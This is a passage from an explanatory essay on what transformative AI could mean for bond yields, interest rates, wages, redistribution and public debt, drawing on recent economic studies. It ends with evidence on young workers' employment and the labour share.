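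By July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi had doubled the sample and renamed the paper *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* It covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. To separate good news about AI progress from bad, they used forecasts from the site Metaculus. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the releases where the forecast moved earlier.

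They checked the result against 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. For the 17 good-news releases, falls this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side, and 4% of the time in a window of 30. The result does not depend on any one release, which matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Removing certain sets of two or three releases can make the result statistically insignificant, but its direction stays the same.

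The new version makes it more likely that AI news moves bonds, but it also makes Curr's interpretation harder to defend. Yields fell after the release of models that made forecasters expect AGI sooner, whereas a fall would be easy to explain if the models had been disappointing.

### Why good news might lower yields

On the simplest theory, investors became gloomier. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or did some of both. An extreme outcome is either human extinction or such abundance that owning assets no longer matters. Bonds are useless to their owners in both cases, so they become more valuable when either seems less likely.

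These numbers are hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the first number adds up to a loss of 1.47 percentage points of annual growth, more than half of the 2.5% that economists forecast in the survey by Karger and colleagues. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, and the later version discusses other explanations at much greater length.

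In a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets. Workers who live on their wages and cannot buy such assets save more in what The Breakdown quotes Maresca as calling "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". The Ramsey rule's logic still applies, but the relevant *g* is that of the people whose saving sets the safe rate, and it may be negative because they expect to become poorer. The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%.

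A year earlier, Maresca had reached the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). Maresca assumes that AI will one day replace all workers and that each household will then control AI labour in proportion to its wealth. Households therefore compete to own capital before that day. Lending money means falling behind other households, so lenders demand a high rate, and one-year interest rates rise to 10-16%. Without this competition, they stay at about 3%, although 30-year rates still rise to 6-7% because growth will eventually reach 30%.

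This reverses the essay's account of saving. Households in the 2025 model save about 80% of income at first, and interest rates are high anyway. Nobody saves that much, and Maresca admits the figure is extreme, so the 10-16% should not be taken as a forecast. In both papers, AI transfers income from workers to the owners of capital, but every household can buy capital in the first paper, while many workers cannot in the second. Real economies contain both kinds of household, and Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". If the second is closer to the truth, low bond yields are very weak evidence of whether investors expect explosive growth.

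A third explanation is that AI makes government debt safer. Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron set this out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026). When productivity grows faster, the American government collects much more tax, while most of its spending hardly changes. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3trn to the value of the debt. They say this would lower yields by about 70 basis points, but the notes to the same article give 101, so the size of the effect is unclear. Either figure is far larger than the 9-basis-point fall they find in ten-year yields over the 15 days around AI releases.

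The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default, which should fall if the debt becomes safer. Lustig and his co-authors expect the gain to come mostly through lower expected inflation and a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds, and both fell around the releases they studied. But even if they are right about small changes in growth, safer debt could not offset the rise in yields that the Ramsey rule predicts in a real explosion. It can remove only the part of the yield that compensates investors for risk, while growth of 30% could add tens of percentage points.

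### The rise in the natural rate

Real interest rates have risen. The natural rate is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many estimates of it for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, after decades of decline. That is about as much as a 10% chance of explosive growth would raise a ten-year yield in the table above. Some policymakers attribute part of the rise to AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to increase investment and reduce saving, as Curr does, and has slightly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity.

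Christensen and Rudebusch tested whether AI news caused the rise in the natural rate by adding up the changes in four daily estimates of it during the three days around each AI release. The total should be positive if AI news had caused the rise, but the estimates fell by 23 to 35 basis points. News about government budgets explains at most about 20% of the rise, and news from the Federal Reserve's meetings explains none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

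The study takes its release dates from Andrews and Farboodi, so it does not independently confirm their findings. It does offer evidence about the cause, because its estimates exclude the premium for holding long-term bonds. A fall in what remains suggests that investors expected lower real rates in future, which safer government debt alone would not explain.

The study does not rule out that AI has raised the natural rate through demand for data centres. Investors learn about that demand from company accounts, bond sales and construction plans, and most of this news arrives on days when nobody releases a model. In *AI Raises Rates Before Boosting Growth*, Moore reports the economist Lukasz Rachel's view that AI may already have pushed up the natural rate even though most of its boost to growth is still to come. If so, heavy borrowing would be raising interest rates before households had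 any reason to save less.

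## What would happen to wages, prices and the division of the gains

Economic growth does not always raise wages. Curr cites the historian Greg Clark's finding that an English construction worker earned the same real wage in 1800 as in 1230, because a growing population absorbed all the extra output. Wages would behave very differently depending on whether AGI replaced workers completely, replaced them only in part, or took over desk work and left people the physical and personal jobs.

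### If AI can do every job

An employer who can run an AI for $10 an hour won't pay a person more than $10 for the same work, so the cost of the AI caps the wage. If that cost halves every year, the cap is $1.25 after three years. Once the cap falls below what people can live on, they depend on income from capital.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains why the ceiling might stop falling. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that AGI can do any job with a finite amount of computing power, or compute. Compute has other uses, so a person who does a job frees machines to produce something else. The wage settles at the value of that extra output:

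wage = output per unit of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

Suppose it takes ten units of compute to replace a nurse, and each unit could produce goods worth $5,000 a year elsewhere. The nurse then earns $50,000 a year. In the long run, the amount of compute needed to replace the nurse and the value of what each unit could produce are both constant, so wages stop growing. Output keeps rising with the amount of compute, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

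This could take a while even after someone builds AGI. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, and a 2023 estimate of about 10^21 for all the world's computers. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. If computing capacity doubles every ten months, it would take almost 14 years to match even the low estimate for brains. The comparison is very rough, since nobody knows how much compute AGI would need to replace a worker.

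Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If a group of workers could earn more by leaving the AGI economy and producing as they used to, the economy would not be using them efficiently, and that cannot last in a competitive market. But the proof starts from an economy with no automation. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gains "much less assured" for today's workers, whose jobs are already partly automated. They cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over workers' most expert tasks.

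The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, but real workers also need equipment. In a model by Trammell and Korinek, owners can put their capital into robots that work alone or into tools for people. When robots improve, owners move capital into robots, leaving people with less equipment. If equipment earns a third of income in the human part of the economy, doubling the robots' efficiency cuts wages by 29%. Wages then rise only if human productivity grows more than half as fast as the robots' efficiency. This seems a serious problem for Restrepo's guarantee, because workers who leave the AGI economy can't take its equipment with them.

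Wages also depend on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise along the way. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can displace workers at once. Workers' pay falls suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do, because their skills are no longer scarce.

### If people remain partly useful

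Wages can soar if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, as Nordhaus (2021) showed in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* Suppose that labour is fixed at 1, capital *K* starts at 1, and the two have equal weights. With an elasticity of substitution of 2:

output = (½√*K* + ½)²

When capital rises from 1 to 100, output rises from 1 to 30.25. The wage, which is what an extra unit of labour adds to output, rises from 0.5 to 2.75. Workers earn 5.5 times as much, yet their share of output falls from 50% to about 9% because output grows faster than pay. The table shows the effects of the same increase in capital at other elasticities.

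| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% |
| Perfect substitution | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% |

With perfect substitution the wage stays at 0.5, because extra machines do nothing to make a worker more productive.

An elasticity of 1 looks best for workers, but an economy with that elasticity would struggle to accumulate so much capital. If people save 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital stops growing when it reaches 25 unless technology improves. With an elasticity of 2, saving alone eventually raises capital above 100.

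Machines are not such good substitutes for workers today. Trammell and Korinek put the current elasticity at no more than 1, and Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate 0.92 for the United States. AI would have to raise the elasticity above 1 before Nordhaus's result could apply.

The high wages might not last either. Trammell and Korinek point out that rising pay gives firms a reason to build machines that used to be too expensive. If a robot that can do everything a nurse does costs $300,000 a year, nurses' pay can't rise above $300,000. Partial replacement of workers may therefore turn into full replacement, as long as machines could do the remaining work at some price.

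Some workers could also lose out even if average pay rises. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants whose skills differ from those of the existing population. In that case the total pay of existing workers rises, but those who do what the newcomers do best may earn less. Curr sees some evidence of very unequal gains in technology firms, which pay superstar wages to their top staff even though an unusually large share of their income goes to owners.

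### If desk workers move to personal services

If AI masters desk work but robotics lags, plumbing, coaching and child care would still need people. In the usual Baumol effect, factories become more productive and pay more, so barbershops have to raise wages or lose their barbers. That would not happen with AGI, because the firms with soaring productivity would not be hiring people. Displaced desk workers would look for jobs as barbers, which would push barbers' pay down.

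Curr suggests that spending by AI owners and elite workers could raise pay instead, as rich people already spend heavily on restaurants and nannies. If 40% of workers have such jobs now and everyone else joins them, spending on their services must rise to 2.5 times its current level to keep pay where it was. At 20% annual growth, the economy reaches 2.5 times its current size in five years, so spending on services could rise enough if it keeps pace with the economy. It may not, because people who live mainly on capital income currently save more than people who live on wages, according to research that Trammell and Korinek cite.

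How far pay could rise depends on whether customers insist on human workers. Restrepo thinks they would eventually accept a machine if it were good enough, even as a therapist, so the wage ceiling would apply to personal services too. Thompson and colleagues find this hard to imagine in sport, where spectators pay to see human struggle. Trammell and Korinek mention child care, the arts and religious services as other possible exceptions. These exceptions seem plausible, but it isn't obvious that such work could employ most of the workforce at good wages.

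*A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*, an Outside the Beltway blog post about the essay, objects that cooking and minding children for the rich is a poor prospect for people who have pleasant, well-paid jobs. Wage figures would not show the loss of pleasant work.

Prices would also diverge. Suppose a child-carer's pay rises from $40,000 to $60,000, pushing up the price of child care by half, while AI cuts the price of manufactured goods by 90%. A former lawyer who earned $100,000 and now works as a child-carer can buy six times as many manufactured goods as before but 60% less child care. Someone who was already a child-carer can buy 15 times as many goods and the same amount of child care. This is what Curr means by "selective abundance". The worst-off would be people who lose a good desk job and spend much of their income on services that rely on human labour.

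### Who gets the gains

The essay's advice to own capital is useful mainly to people with money to invest. Curr finds well-paid engineers in Silicon Valley saving for the day their labour loses its value, but most workers can save much less.

Tyler Cowen would rather people paid attention to how much the economy grows than to how the gains are divided. The arithmetic partly supports him. With an elasticity of 2, capital earns 27.5 of the 30.25 units of output in the example above, so a 10% tax on capital income would raise enough to double workers' incomes. With perfect substitution, the same tax would raise ten times the total wage bill. Both results hold only if the tax does not discourage investment.

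But even if growth makes redistribution affordable, people still have to vote for it. Thompson and colleagues worry that the shareholders of AGI firms could gain overwhelming political power. Governments would also need different taxes, because wage taxes would raise less relative to output as wages shrink as a share of it. In the example with an elasticity of 2, revenue from a 30% tax on wages falls from 15% of output at the start to less than 3% at the end.

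Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. Autor and Kausik offer Norway as a precedent because it invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. A public fund would have to buy its stake before the boom made capital expensive, or take it through taxation.

### Public debt

Faster growth might seem to solve the problem of government debt. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, expects that even 7% growth would make fiscal problems "evaporate" for all but the most profligate governments. This is right if interest rates stay low. The ratio of debt to GDP changes each year as follows:

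new ratio = old ratio × (1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*) + deficit before interest

If a government's debt equals GDP and its budget balances before interest, ten years of 20% growth and a 3% real interest rate would reduce the debt to 22% of GDP. But under the Ramsey rule, such growth would also raise the interest rate. The table uses 20% growth, an impatience rate of 2% and the values of σ (the willingness to let consumption vary) from the earlier example on share prices.

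| σ | Real interest rate | Debt after ten years (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 538% |
| 1 | 22% | 118% |
| 1.5 | 15.3% | 67% |

The gap between the interest rate and the growth rate matters more than the interest bill. At an interest rate of 22%, the government owes interest equal to 22% of GDP, but it can borrow most of that without raising the debt ratio because GDP is growing at almost the same rate. A surplus of 1.7% of GDP before interest keeps the ratio steady. At an interest rate of 42%, the government would need a surplus of 18%, and the money would go to bondholders just as people who had lost their jobs were asking for help.

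Governments with long-term, fixed-rate debt would have some protection, because they pay the new rate only when they refinance. Governments would suffer most if rates rose well before growth did. At an interest rate of 10% and growth of 2%, debt that a government had to refinance in full would rise from 100% to 125% of GDP in three years. A country that missed the boom but had to pay investors 22%, which Curr calls a "brutal squeeze", would owe about six times its GDP after ten years, unless it defaulted first.

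### Jobs and the labour share so far

Economists cannot yet test these outcomes against data, because the outcomes depend on AGI and on growth many times faster than any rich country has now. They can only check whether existing AI has started to replace workers.

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting employment concerns young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. This was mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers had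 no comparable gap, and there was no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

AI seems likely to have contributed to this gap, but the size of its effect is unknown. In *Looking for the Ladder*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think-tank, Iscenko and Millet (2026) blamed an earlier version of the pattern on the sharp rise in interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. It also remains when they exclude technology firms, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring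 now depend more on the method used.

Canadian evidence points the other way. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. A later Statistics Canada study attributed little of the decline in youth hiring to AI, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* notes that Canadian firms have been hiring less regardless of exposure. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, but it measured the change from 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

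Even if AI explained the whole American gap, it would still be hard to tell which of the essay's outcomes is coming. The outcomes differ mainly in what happens to pay, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay has hardly moved. A wage ceiling would lower pay in jobs that AI can do, while a boom in personal services would raise pay for carers and cooks.

The American labour share began to decline long before generative AI. Autor and Kausik report that it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019.

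A falling labour share need not mean falling wages, because the average wage is that share multiplied by output per worker. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling share itself produced about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. That estimate looks fragile because their formula depends on the units in which they measure capital per hour worked. Switching from dollars to thousands of dollars would apparently turn the gain into a loss. The labour share would fall whether AI replaced workers fully or only in part, so a further decline would not show which was happening. Economists could distinguish the two only if pay rose many times over, or stopped rising while output soared.
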